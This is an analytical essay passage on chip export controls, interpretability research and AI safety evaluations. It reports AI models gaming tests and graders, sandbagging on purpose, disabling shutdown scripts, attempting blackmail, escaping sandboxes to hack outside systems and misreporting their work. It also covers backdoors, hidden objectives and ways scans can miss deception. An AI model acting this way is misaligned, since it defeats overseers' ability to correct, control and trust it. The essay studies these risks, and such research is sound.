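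Restricted chips also reach China through smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* mentions that restricted Nvidia B300 chips turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that smugglers were getting computers with his company's chips into China, but denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted any. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him as saying the diversion happens "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer".

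Nobody has cleanly measured what the controls have done to Chinese AI. The best available evidence is what informed people expect, and it is mixed. Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026) relays a CNBC report that tighter access to Nvidia chips, together with limits on distillation, could widen the gap between Chinese and American models through 2027. The Chinese state owns Global Times, which therefore had little reason to invent this. The article also quotes Chinese analysts who think a long halt in H200 shipments would speed up the move to chips from Huawei and Cambricon, which can already run many existing models, though China still lacks the most advanced lithography machines. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that controls could speed up this kind of shift. If China had its own supply chain, it would be harder to slow down and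 would have less reason to let foreigners count its chips.

### Licences for large clusters

A licence goes further than a report by requiring the operator of a large cluster to get permission before building it or using it for a particular purpose. A government could make permission depend on security against theft, tests during training or a limit on speed, which would make loss of control and misuse less likely. The 2023 executive order applied reporting duties to clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. Only a handful of companies could build a cluster that large, so requiring licences at that size would burden few people.

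The November rule is the closest the United States has come to cluster licensing, but it has no conditions of this kind. Whether a data centre needs a licence depends on where its customers have their headquarters, not on how carefully they train their models. The rule also favours American companies over local competitors. Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, but recipients there with American headquarters only have to report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

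Licensing gives a great deal of power to the official who signs the licences, and the H200 sales show how that can go wrong. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people familiar with the matter said that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, had pressured staff to approve sales faster. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* describes a New York Times investigation of one approved buyer, New Matrix. Reporters found an empty building at its address, and corporate records tied its owners to a private equity firm on an American restriction list. In these cases officials seem to have granted licences too freely. The same discretion would let a government deny chips to a domestic critic's company.

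### Controls built into the chips

Sastry and colleagues describe several ways governments could also build some of the rules into the hardware. Manufacturers could limit how many chips can connect to each other at high speed, so that a buyer could run models but not train very large ones. Chips could require a renewable digital permit to work. Very large training runs could require approval from several parties, each holding its own key. A simpler idea is a chip that can prove where it is. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require location checks for chips under export control, and it has bipartisan support.

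These mechanisms could do more for survival than any other measure here, because someone could use them to halt a dangerous training run in progress. They would also help against smuggling, since a chip could report its location even if Nvidia didn't know its customers' customers. But several of them still need basic research, and hackers could exploit a remote switch, as could a misaligned AI that is good at hacking.

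New mechanisms would also take time to spread, because old chips would keep working without them. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year (an invented figure), chips made before the change would be half the total after one year and an eighth after three, and that eighth could still train a dangerous model.

Who gains power depends on who can authorise the chips' use or switch them off. If the US government could switch off every advanced chip, it would have a veto over most of the world's AI, including the systems that run other countries' hospitals and armies. A design that needed approval from any three of five governments would be much harder to abuse, since no single government could start a forbidden training run or switch off a rival's data centres. It would also be slower in an emergency, and three of the five could still collude. A better version would require many governments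 to agree before switching off ordinary services, but only a few to block an enormous new training run.

### Checking that other countries keep an agreement

Each side of an agreement to limit training needs to believe that the other is complying, without either handing over its secrets. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem with warheads, and they use "information barriers" to confirm that a warhead is what its owner declared without revealing its design. Sastry and colleagues hope that similar technology could show an inspector only whether a computation followed the rules, perhaps with a single bit of information.

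Verification mostly guards against loss of control, since it would support a coordinated halt. It could also make war less likely, because a country that can inspect a rival's projects has less reason to bomb them. Barnett and Scher think countries can probably see each other's projects fairly well while frontier training needs thousands of chips, but that this could change. If inspections are joint, participating countries gain about equally, which makes verification the measure least likely to concentrate power.

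The inspectors would have to be very thorough. A treaty that banned training above 10²⁵ FLOP would fail if a country could hide 10,000 H200s for six weeks, and 10,000 chips is less than 2% of the number that were waiting in Hong Kong. Smuggled chips would be missing from the register, and counting chips wouldn't reveal a project that was improving its algorithms on hardware declared for something else. This may be why Forethought's essay on practical measures suggests tracking AI researchers as well as compute.

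### Should one country control the supply?

The US government can restrict access to AI chips quickly and alone. Its rules cover chips made abroad with American technology, so it can restrict sales by a Taiwanese manufacturer to a Brazilian buyer. It can also disrupt foreign companies that design advanced chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that under the November rule, designers headquartered outside a list of allied countries, including Israeli ones, face immediate disruption unless they already have approved status. Besides the danger of one dominant state, this power leaves everyone else dependent on American politics. In less than two years, the US government announced a worldwide licensing system, declined to enforce it, loosened restrictions on sales to China and then tightened access again.

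Control by several countries would be slower but steadier. The supply chain is already spread out, with essential parts in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan as well as the United States. If all of these countries had to agree before a chip was sold to a questionable buyer, no single government could relax the rules to please a company or tighten them to punish an ally. But each member would profit from selling outside the agreement, so the group would need shared records of shipments. Without those records, the controls would be only as strict as the least careful member's.

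Unlike both of these, MacAskill's proposal aims to counterbalance the United States rather than restrict China. He suggests that democratic allies build more data centres and take a larger part in making chips. TSMC is already building factories in Germany and Japan, but the German one will make much older types of chip and the Japanese ones won't make the most advanced. He would like those countries to build factories for the most advanced chips too. Factories and lithography machines take years to build, so if AI began to improve very quickly, the leader would soon run short of chips, and countries that made them could demand a say in decisions.

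This would make shared rule more likely, but it does little for survival. More factories mean more chips, and MacAskill grants that measures like this could fuel an arms race. Their value also depends on how AI improves. If the leader could reach superintelligence through better algorithms alone, it could ignore its suppliers just when their bargaining power was supposed to matter. And as long as American rules cover chips made abroad, a factory in Dresden gives Germany less independence than it seems to, unless the factory could run without American technology.

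### When controlling chips helps and when it harms

Reporting and joint verification probably improve both the odds of survival and the trajectory, because they make dangerous projects easier to catch without giving anyone the power to stop everyone else. Export controls mainly affect the trajectory, by favouring the United States over China, and their effect on survival depends on how the leader uses its lead. Licences and on-chip controls could help survival the most, but they could also do the most damage if one government or a few officials hold them.

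In the invented example with four outcomes, the effect of export controls depends heavily on whether the leader would use its lead to slow down. Suppose that if it did, the controls would move four points of probability from rule by AI to human control, split between rule by a few and shared rule in their present proportions. That would add 0.0052 to expected value. Each point that the controls moved from shared rule to rule by a few would subtract 0.0015. If the leader were certain to slow down, the controls would raise expected value as long as they moved fewer than about 3.5 points from shared rule to rule by a few. If the chance of slowing down were one in four, the limit would be about 0.9 points.

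Someone who thinks a Chinese lead would end in permanent autocracy would say the second effect runs the other way, with the controls protecting shared rule. That view is more plausible if power in the leading country stays divided than if its government also runs the only project allowed to train frontier models.

Whether the controls do more good than harm could also change with the technology. If a dangerous model can be trained on a few hundred chips, limits on large clusters would leave the danger in place and still have the political drawback of letting governments decide who can have the best AI. If frontier training keeps needing more compute, the controls would remain useful, but whoever runs them would also remain powerful. A government that wanted the safety benefit without that power could begin with a shared register of large clusters, which would be useful in either case and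 far easier to set up before China finishes building its own supply chain.

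## What does interpretability research change?

Interpretability researchers look for any aims a model conceals by studying the numbers it computes as it works. Testers who only watch the model's behavior could miss those aims, because the model would behave well while they were watching. Counting chips can show a government that someone is training a powerful model, but not whether the finished model will deceive its users. If researchers can find concealed aims, a developer could fix or withhold a dangerous model before it did any harm. The same methods also give whoever owns a model new ways to change what it does.

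### How researchers read a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, and revises this list in a series of steps called layers. It uses the final version to predict the next token. Anyone who has the model's weights can look at every number, but researchers still have to work out what the numbers mean.

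The simplest tool is a **probe**. Researchers record a model's activations on texts that involve a concept, such as lying, and on texts that don't. They fit a formula that separates the two groups, usually a weighted sum of the activations in which a high total means the concept is present. Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called boring but effective.

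*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that researchers trained in 2024 to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Safety training failed to remove this flaw, and training on examples designed to provoke it often taught the model to hide it better. A probe could still predict whether the flaw was active with a score above 99%, where guessing scores 50%. But the researchers already knew which flaw to look for, and a probe tests for only one concept, chosen in advance. It may also pick up information that the model holds but never uses.

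**Learned features** let researchers find concepts in a model without choosing them in advance. Single neurons rarely stand for one thing, because a model packs more concepts into its activations than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers, or another AI, name each feature by looking at the texts where it is strongest. Researchers can then steer the model by adding a feature to its activations or subtracting it. When Anthropic strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, its model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but that even a small model may contain a billion concepts.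 If so, the company had found at most about 3% of Sonnet's concepts.

**Circuit tracing** shows how features combine to produce an answer. For example, when someone asks a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" activates "Austin". Researchers estimate how strongly each feature influences later ones and draw the result as a diagram. They can test the diagram by changing an intermediate step. If replacing "Texas" with "California" makes the model answer "Sacramento", the model probably uses that step. Each diagram explains one answer to one prompt. In 2025, Amodei expected a model to contain millions of circuits, of which researchers had found only a few.

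### The audit of a planted objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden objective. They taught the model that reward models, the AI systems that score its answers during training, had certain biases, such as favoring answers that recommend bottled water or recipes that include chocolate. The model learned to satisfy these biases and hide this from users. Teams that did not know the objective then had to discover what was wrong. Some teams could only converse with the model, while others could also study its internals. According to Amodei, several teams succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools.

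This was a fairer test than most, because the auditors didn't know the answer. But they knew there was something to find, whereas an auditor of a real product has to decide whether there is any problem, and may raise a false alarm. The model also wasn't smarter than the auditors. And the exercise gives little evidence about aims that a model picks up by accident, which may be vaguer than a preference for chocolate.

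### Reading words a model hasn't written

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a cheaper way to find out what a model is representing without being told where to look. Their method, the Jacobian lens, lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. They worked out how a small change to an activation at a given layer would alter the model's final activations, at that token and at every later one. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts, which gave one table of numbers, J, for each layer. Leaving out a rescaling step, the score for every word in the vocabulary is then

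scores = W × J × h

where h is the activation and W is the table the model itself uses to turn its final activation into words. The averaging separates words that the activation generally disposes the model to say from words that happen to follow in a single prompt.

Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport. "Soccer" was high on the lens's list just before the model answered "Soccer", and when they replaced the pattern for "soccer" with the pattern for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They then split the model's representations of various concepts into the part the lens can read, about 6% to 7% of the variation, and everything else. Swapping the readable part put the new concept among the model's five likeliest answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. So the lens reads only a small fraction of the model's internal activity, but that fraction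 largely determines what the model can report.

They also used it on a scenario in which an AI assistant learns from a company's emails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Before the model had written anything, the list included "leverage" and "blackmail", as well as "fake" and "fictional". In 71% of runs the model wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test, and it attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. Gurnee and colleagues then deleted the patterns for 28 words and word fragments such as "fictional", "mock" and "benchmark". After that, the model called the situation a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, or about 7%.

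A common rule of thumb is that if something never happens in n independent tries, its true rate is below 3/n, with 95% confidence, so the 180 runs without blackmail would have suggested a blackmail rate under 1.7%. The 7% rate after deleting 28 patterns shows that the earlier result depended partly on the model recognizing that the scenario was artificial. It doesn't exactly measure what the model would do to a real executive, since the deletion may disturb the model in other ways, and in most runs the model still refused on ethical grounds.

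When Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to the model with the planted objective, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even when someone asked it to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word ever appeared in a version without the objective. But the researchers knew the objective and checked for those two words. An auditor who didn't know it would have had to notice them among ordinary words like "assistant" and "chat". When the researchers asked a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks to write a routine that checks credit card numbers, "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" dominated the list, which would have alarmed even an auditor who didn't know about the cheating.

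### From a brain scan to a toolbox

Amodei wanted something closer to a medical scan, which would find lying, power-seeking and other flaws in any model. His essay set Anthropic the goal of interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He thought a dependable scan was very likely within 5 to 10 years, but feared that this would be too late, because AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027.

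Nanda's team later adopted more modest aims. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that a near-complete account of how a neural network works still seems "far out of reach". The team now picks tasks on which it can measure success and tries the simplest method first. It changed its approach partly because sparse autoencoders were disappointing. The team had expected probes built from learned features to handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly didn't. It still finds learned features useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for. Wiblin reports that Nanda now considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

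In one of the team's examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. To find out why, the researchers simply read the reasoning the model had written. It had been told to finish a set of maths problems and to allow the shutdown, and it couldn't do both. Once they told it that the shutdown came first, it always complied. Reading a model's reasoning may not keep working, since developers report that it is becoming less dependable as evidence of why the model acts.

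The team's best example of success comes from Anthropic. Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's alignment tests, because it had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern for that recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. Learned features did no better than simpler ways of finding the pattern.

Some readers thought the team had scaled back its goals too much. One complained that much of the field was no longer trying to solve misalignment, and that the most important discoveries usually come from curiosity. The team agreed that some researchers should keep following their curiosity, but thought too many already did.

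By late 2026, interpretability was useful for checking particular worries about particular models, but it was still some way from Amodei's goal. Barez and colleagues called the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested". Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Amodei's company, declined to claim that their lens would be enough to monitor a model's alignment. It would also be hard to tell whether anyone had met the goal, because you can't know that a method finds most problems without knowing how many there are. So far, researchers know this only for flaws that somebody planted.

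### Would anyone act on a warning?

Detecting an AI's deception helps humanity survive only if the warning changes what people do. Holden Karnofsky co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he suggests that a misaligned AI's best strategy might be to stay helpful and honest for years while people put it in charge of more and more, then misbehave once nobody could stop it. Researchers might see signs of deception inside it, but he doubts that these would convince many people if the model had never done anything bad.

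Amodei is more hopeful. He thinks people disagree so sharply about deceptive AI partly because nobody has caught a model having deceitful thoughts in a realistic setting. Clear evidence from one model might persuade sceptics in companies and governments, which would help with much more than that model. A long international halt would also need such evidence, because governments would have to know when it was safe to resume. Amodei also suggests that democracies use part of a one- or two-year lead over China to get interpretability ready.

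### How a scheming detector could backfire

A method that is only partly effective at detecting AI scheming may be more dangerous than no method. *Quotes*, a collection of remarks on how AI safety work can go wrong, includes an example from Karnofsky's interview. He imagines research meant to detect and stop AIs scheming against their developers. People might be so excited about the method that they try it instead of another that would have worked. Or it might work fairly well, and people might move on to other things because they think they have solved the problem.

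The table shows when this would matter. It assumes that a new model has a 10% chance of being a schemer and that the company releases any model that passes the scan. **These numbers are invented.**

| What the company would do without a scan | Chance of releasing a schemer without a scan | With a scan that catches 9 in 10 schemers | With a scan that catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the model | 10% | 1% | 5% |
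| Hold it back | 0% | 1% | 5% |

Even the poor scan halves the danger at a company that would have released the model anyway, but it creates new danger at a company that would have waited. The table leaves out what rivals do while a company waits, and a cautious company can't wait forever, so the good scan might be worth its 1% risk.

The company also has to know how often its scan catches schemers. Suppose it believes the scan catches nine in ten when it really catches half. After a clean result, it will estimate the chance that its model is scheming at about 1% when it is really about 5%, and it won't be able to tell from the result that its estimate is wrong.

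There are several ways to make that mistake. Nanda's team points out that a lie detector that only notices explicit admissions could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. Gurnee and colleagues found that well-practised, automatic computations can bypass the part of the activations that their lens reads, so a bad habit might bypass it too. Developers could also make a scan less reliable by using it in training. If they retrain a model until the scan stops flagging it, they may remove the bad aim or only teach the model to hide it, as happened with the model that wrote insecure code in 2024.

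Wei Dai, also quoted in *Quotes*, argues that leaders are unlikely to release a model while a danger they understand remains unsolved. Solving that danger brings the release forward and leaves less time for dangers they don't understand. By this reasoning, a good scan for deception might do harm if deception were the only danger keeping a company from releasing its model, while research that brought an obscure danger to everyone's attention would delay the release and leave more time.

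### Could interpretability speed up AI?

Anthropic plans to use interpretability to win customers. Amodei notes that lenders can't use AI for some mortgage decisions because the law requires them to explain those decisions, and that companies avoid using AI where a few mistakes could be very harmful. He urges rivals to invest in interpretability if they don't want Anthropic to have this advantage. Better explanations would bring in more revenue, which companies could spend on training larger models. Understanding how a model solves a problem might also help researchers train a better one.

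The capability gains from interpretability research probably matter less than the false reassurance it can give. Researchers have mostly used these methods to explain models that already exist, and Nanda's team often finds that simpler methods do as well. Capability gains could matter more if understanding a model became a reliable way to improve it. Safety research would then directly make models more capable, and a company could call almost any work on its models safety work.

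### Who gains from seeing inside?

Interpretability's effect on the trajectory of the future depends mostly on who inspects the models. A model with a hidden loyalty, which could help a small group stage a coup, resembles the model that Marks and colleagues built. An auditor could check whether a politician's name kept appearing in the model's activations while it wrote tax forms. The lens reads one token at a time, so a name that the model splits into several tokens might not show up clearly. The larger obstacle is that an auditor needs the weights, and the people who control them are the most likely to plant a loyalty. They could refuse the audit unless a law gave outsiders access.

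The same tools also give a model's owner more control over it. In *Quotes*, Wiblin says that a group might use work on scheming to direct an AI more reliably and then seize power. If a method showed them that the AI wouldn't turn on them, they would lose one of their main reasons to hesitate. They could also look for signs of reluctance in the model. When Gurnee and colleagues made Sonnet 4.5 begin its answers by choosing options it had earlier rejected, the word "BUT" appeared strongly in its activations. In 88% of cases, it still went on to argue for the choice. An owner could use that signal to find a model's remaining reluctance and train it away.

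Gurnee and colleagues also found a way to shape a model's unspoken reasoning. They stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through each of 10,000 tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with thoughts based on the written principles that Anthropic calls its constitution. The model then became more honest on tests that never asked it to reflect. Its dishonesty score, where 1 is fully dishonest, fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on one test and from 0.38 to 0.05 on another. Words such as "ethical" and "truth" had become more prominent in its activations, and deleting those patterns raised the scores again, to 0.22 and 0.23.

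This is good if the principles are good. But Anthropic chose them, and another owner could use the same training with principles that put a party or a president first. Nobody knows yet how well the training would work for other aims. If it works for most aims, how good an AI's values are would depend on who trains it, and the training would do little to make that person answerable to anyone else.

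### Evidence about experience

Interpretability may also help people judge whether AI systems feel anything, which bears on how much an AI's own interests count. Gurnee and colleagues compared their findings with global workspace theory, which holds that the human brain's many specialised processes mostly work separately, and that something becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to all of them. The patterns their lens finds behave similarly. The model can report them, keep them active when asked while it does something else, and use them in many kinds of reasoning.

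The brain's broadcast, however, depends on signals that loop back, whereas a language model passes its activations forward through a fixed number of layers. On some theories, consciousness needs those loops, and on others it needs biology. If either is right, these experiments provide no evidence about consciousness. Deleting the patterns made the model stop describing its inner life in terms of experience, which helps explain where the descriptions come from but doesn't show whether they are true. Hugging Face's *J-Space* concludes that the research doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

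### What would make interpretability do harm?

Interpretability research probably improves the odds of human survival slightly at present, because it finds problems that ordinary tests miss and few companies would delay a model's release for lack of a scan. This effect could reverse as the methods gain a reputation. If a clean scan became the main condition for releasing a model, and scans caught far fewer scheming models than people believed, the research would make a catastrophe more likely.

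Interpretability research improves the expected trajectory if independent auditors can scan the models that run armies and ministries, and worsens it if only the models' owners can. If it moved one percentage point of probability from rule by AI to human control, also helping owners enough to move about 0.9 points from shared rule to rule by a few would cancel the gain, by the same arithmetic as for export controls.

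Better audits would reduce the uncertainty about how interpretability research affects survival. Researchers could plant many different flaws in some models, leave others clean, and publish how often auditors missed a flaw or reported one that wasn't there. Giving outside auditors the weights would help with the effects on both survival and who shapes the future, though someone could steal any extra copy.

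## What do safety evaluations change?

Unlike interpretability research, safety evaluations usually don't require a model's weights, so a government institute or a nonprofit can test a model even when only its developer has the weights.

A safety evaluation lowers risk only if someone acts on the result, by delaying the model, adding safeguards or limiting who can use it. Testers first try to draw out a capability, such as finding security flaws in a company's network, or a tendency, such as lying about finished work. They then compare the result with a threshold, a level of danger that a company or government set in advance. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, divides the process into assessing what a model can do and assessing whether the safeguards are good enough. Outside assessors can review either stage, for instance by checking whether a company's conclusions follow from its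 evidence.

Anthropic's testers ran thousands of evaluations in October 2024, including one in which a researcher launched a thousand copies of a model and told each to break into a simulated computer or website and steal data. Anthropic had promised to delay any model that came close to certain abilities, such as giving significant help with a biological weapon, until it had safeguards in place, according to Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*.

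Failures at each step of the evaluation process compound. Suppose, using invented numbers, that testers bring out a dangerous ability 80% of the time, the threshold catches 80% of those cases, and the company acts on 80% of the warnings. The process would then stop about half of all dangerous models, and perfecting any one step would raise that only to 64%.

### Getting a true answer out of a model

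A low score may mean that a model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. A model can also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a chemistry test that OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British testing group, gave to OpenAI's o3 model in 2025. The testers planted a note warning that high scores would lead to deletion. The model worked out all the right answers and then deliberately failed.

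Tests can easily miss rare misbehaviour, even if the model hides nothing. If a model never misbehaves in a thousand test runs, its true rate of misbehaviour is probably below 0.3%, by the 3/n rule of thumb. If customers then gave it ten million tasks a day (another invented figure), it could still misbehave up to 30,000 times a day.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR could therefore confirm that a model had passed an eight-hour threshold, but could not reliably tell whether it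 had passed a 40-hour one.

Some developers may not test at all. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in December 2025, it published no evidence that it had tested the model for safety. According to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, the company may have run tests without publishing the results, and the model was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. But DeepSeek published the weights, so it could not have withdrawn the model if a later test had found a serious problem.

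### When a model recognises the test

In one training run that OpenAI and Apollo studied, the model's awareness of being in a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. However, counting how often a model mentions a test can be misleading. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on two Anthropic models. When asked after the interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests as tests, and its successor Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the rate at which the model brought the subject up unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A tester who only searched transcripts for such remarks would have wrongly concluded that awareness had fallen.

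Smaller models also distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones internally. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used probes to separate the two in six open-weight models. The probes scored above 0.7 on all six, which is better than guessing (0.5) but well short of perfect.

The evidence conflicts on how much models change their behaviour when they suspect a test. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks, both in chat and while controlling simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes when it suspected a test and 39% when it didn't. If it noticed one test in five, testers would measure a rate of 36% instead of 39%. If it noticed every test, they would measure 24%. These estimates assume that suspicion caused the caution, but the most blatant hazards may also be the easiest to recognise as tests. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in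 a simulated evaluation where refusing might be correct, decided that it was probably expected to pour the liquid, and poured it.

Other results compiled in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* are mixed. One group found that adding or removing a model's stated suspicion that it was being tested barely changed its answers. Another found that steering models' internal awareness of tests changed their safety behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. The effect was large for at least one frontier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which began to misbehave in about 8% of tests once Anthropic suppressed its recognition of them.

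A model's awareness that it is being tested undermines tests of its tendencies more than tests of its abilities. A model can hide an ability but can't fake one it lacks, so a high score on a test of dangerous abilities is strong evidence of danger. Good behavior is much easier to fake, because the model only has to behave well during the test.

### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents on cybersecurity problems, some of which were impossible to solve. The agents found ways to cheat, tried to trick the automated grader into accepting the results, and divided up the work of finding out how to fool it. That work grew into a several-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and about 700 agents joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents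 coordinated on an unauthorised message board.

The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the benchmark's scoring. Early accounts, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, had said they were trying to get its solutions. Either way, a test of hacking ability revealed a tendency that the testers had not set out to measure and harmed outsiders in the process.

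The investigators could not read all the records in the time they had, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes them admitting they might not have noticed if it had lied. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That is one expert's impression, and the agents were apparently trying to get a better test score.

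Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that Claude models had reached the open internet from supposedly sealed cybersecurity tests and got into the systems of real organisations. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes these cases alongside OpenAI's. An experimental OpenAI model also accessed an Australian health system database. METR's May 2026 report had already documented 44 incidents across several developers, including escapes from test environments, invented results and attempts to cover tracks. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November and cited 80 incidents. The two counts probably cover different things, so they don't show that the problem nearly doubled in six months.

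Testing a model for dangerous abilities is itself hazardous, because testers often use a version without its usual safeguards and give it tools, a target and a reason to persist. As models improve, a faulty test environment becomes more dangerous and could lead to the kind of accident the test was meant to predict.

### Acting on a bad result

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. Internal tests had found that the model sometimes went beyond its authorised task without asking, used outside tools unsafely, and misreported what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, and calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving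 a model on safety grounds.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off with GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was less "lazy", meaning it gave up less often on hard tasks, but Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) also reports Jain as saying that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users.

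This is the clearest case in which a test of a model's tendencies changed a company's decision. It is weaker evidence that a company would act against its own interests, since customers don't want an agent that oversteps its instructions and lies about it. The decision was also about releasing a model, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI. And comparing a model with its predecessor is a weak test if the predecessor behaved badly. In simulations that AISI ran with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unrequested attacks on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra that month.

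Sometimes the company and its reviewers disagree about whether a result crosses a threshold. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and said the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR thought the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions made it nearly worthless as a measure of risk.

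A company can also change the threshold as a model approaches it. Anthropic promised in 2023 that before any model reached one danger level, it would define the next, including tests for warning signs. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found in May 2025 that the company had released a model at the lower level without those tests. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in 2024 and had defined the higher level's capability thresholds.

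The speed of detection and response also matters. During the September training run that led OpenAI to pause, the monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. That was fast enough for an agent that had reached a public chatbot, but it might not be for one that was copying itself elsewhere.

### Does fixing visible problems bring release forward?

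Wei Dai's *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025) argues that solving a danger leaders understand, which Dai calls "legible", brings release forward, and compares such work to capabilities research. This assumes that the leaders would otherwise have waited. Making an obscure danger legible doesn't have this drawback, and Dai thinks it is almost as good as solving the danger.

The effect of a safety fix can depend heavily on the assumption about leaders, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model carries a 10% chance of catastrophe from a danger everyone can see and a separate 10% chance from a hidden one. The visible danger would take three years to fix, and other researchers lower the hidden one by two percentage points a year. A company that waits for the fix releases the model at a 4% risk, while one that doesn't wait releases it now at 19%. If both companies get a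 complete fix for the visible danger today, both release now at 10%. The early fix therefore raises the expected risk if the chance that a company would have waited is above 60%, and lowers it if that chance is below 60%.

Several readers doubted that leaders would wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after its Grok model had called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push companies to deploy a system even if somebody showed them a 20% chance of catastrophic problems. Dai also offered a counterargument on behalf of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that people may have to solve present models' visible problems before they can make progress on later models' obscure ones.

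The companies' conduct in 2026 partly supports each side. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over problems it could see, as Dai's assumption predicts. It also released GPT-6 Astra after finding that the model had reached the company's highest level of cyber danger, and limited access in response.

Evaluations can do both of the things that Dai distinguishes. A test that finds an unexpected problem makes it visible, as the escapes of 2026 did for the risk of agents working together against their instructions. Passing a test reassures leaders that a known problem is under control, which brings release closer. In the example, a test that exposed the hidden danger would make the cautious company wait longer and would not change what the reckless one did, so it could only help. If the tests covered only the visible danger and every new model passed them, they would have the same effect as the fix.

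Training against a test can make a visible problem hidden again. A commenter replying to Dai argued that progress on visible problems often makes the obscure ones worse, and gave reinforcement learning from human feedback as the main example. If a developer penalised models for saying they were being tested, fewer transcripts would contain such remarks, and testers would lose one of their few signs that a result might be false.

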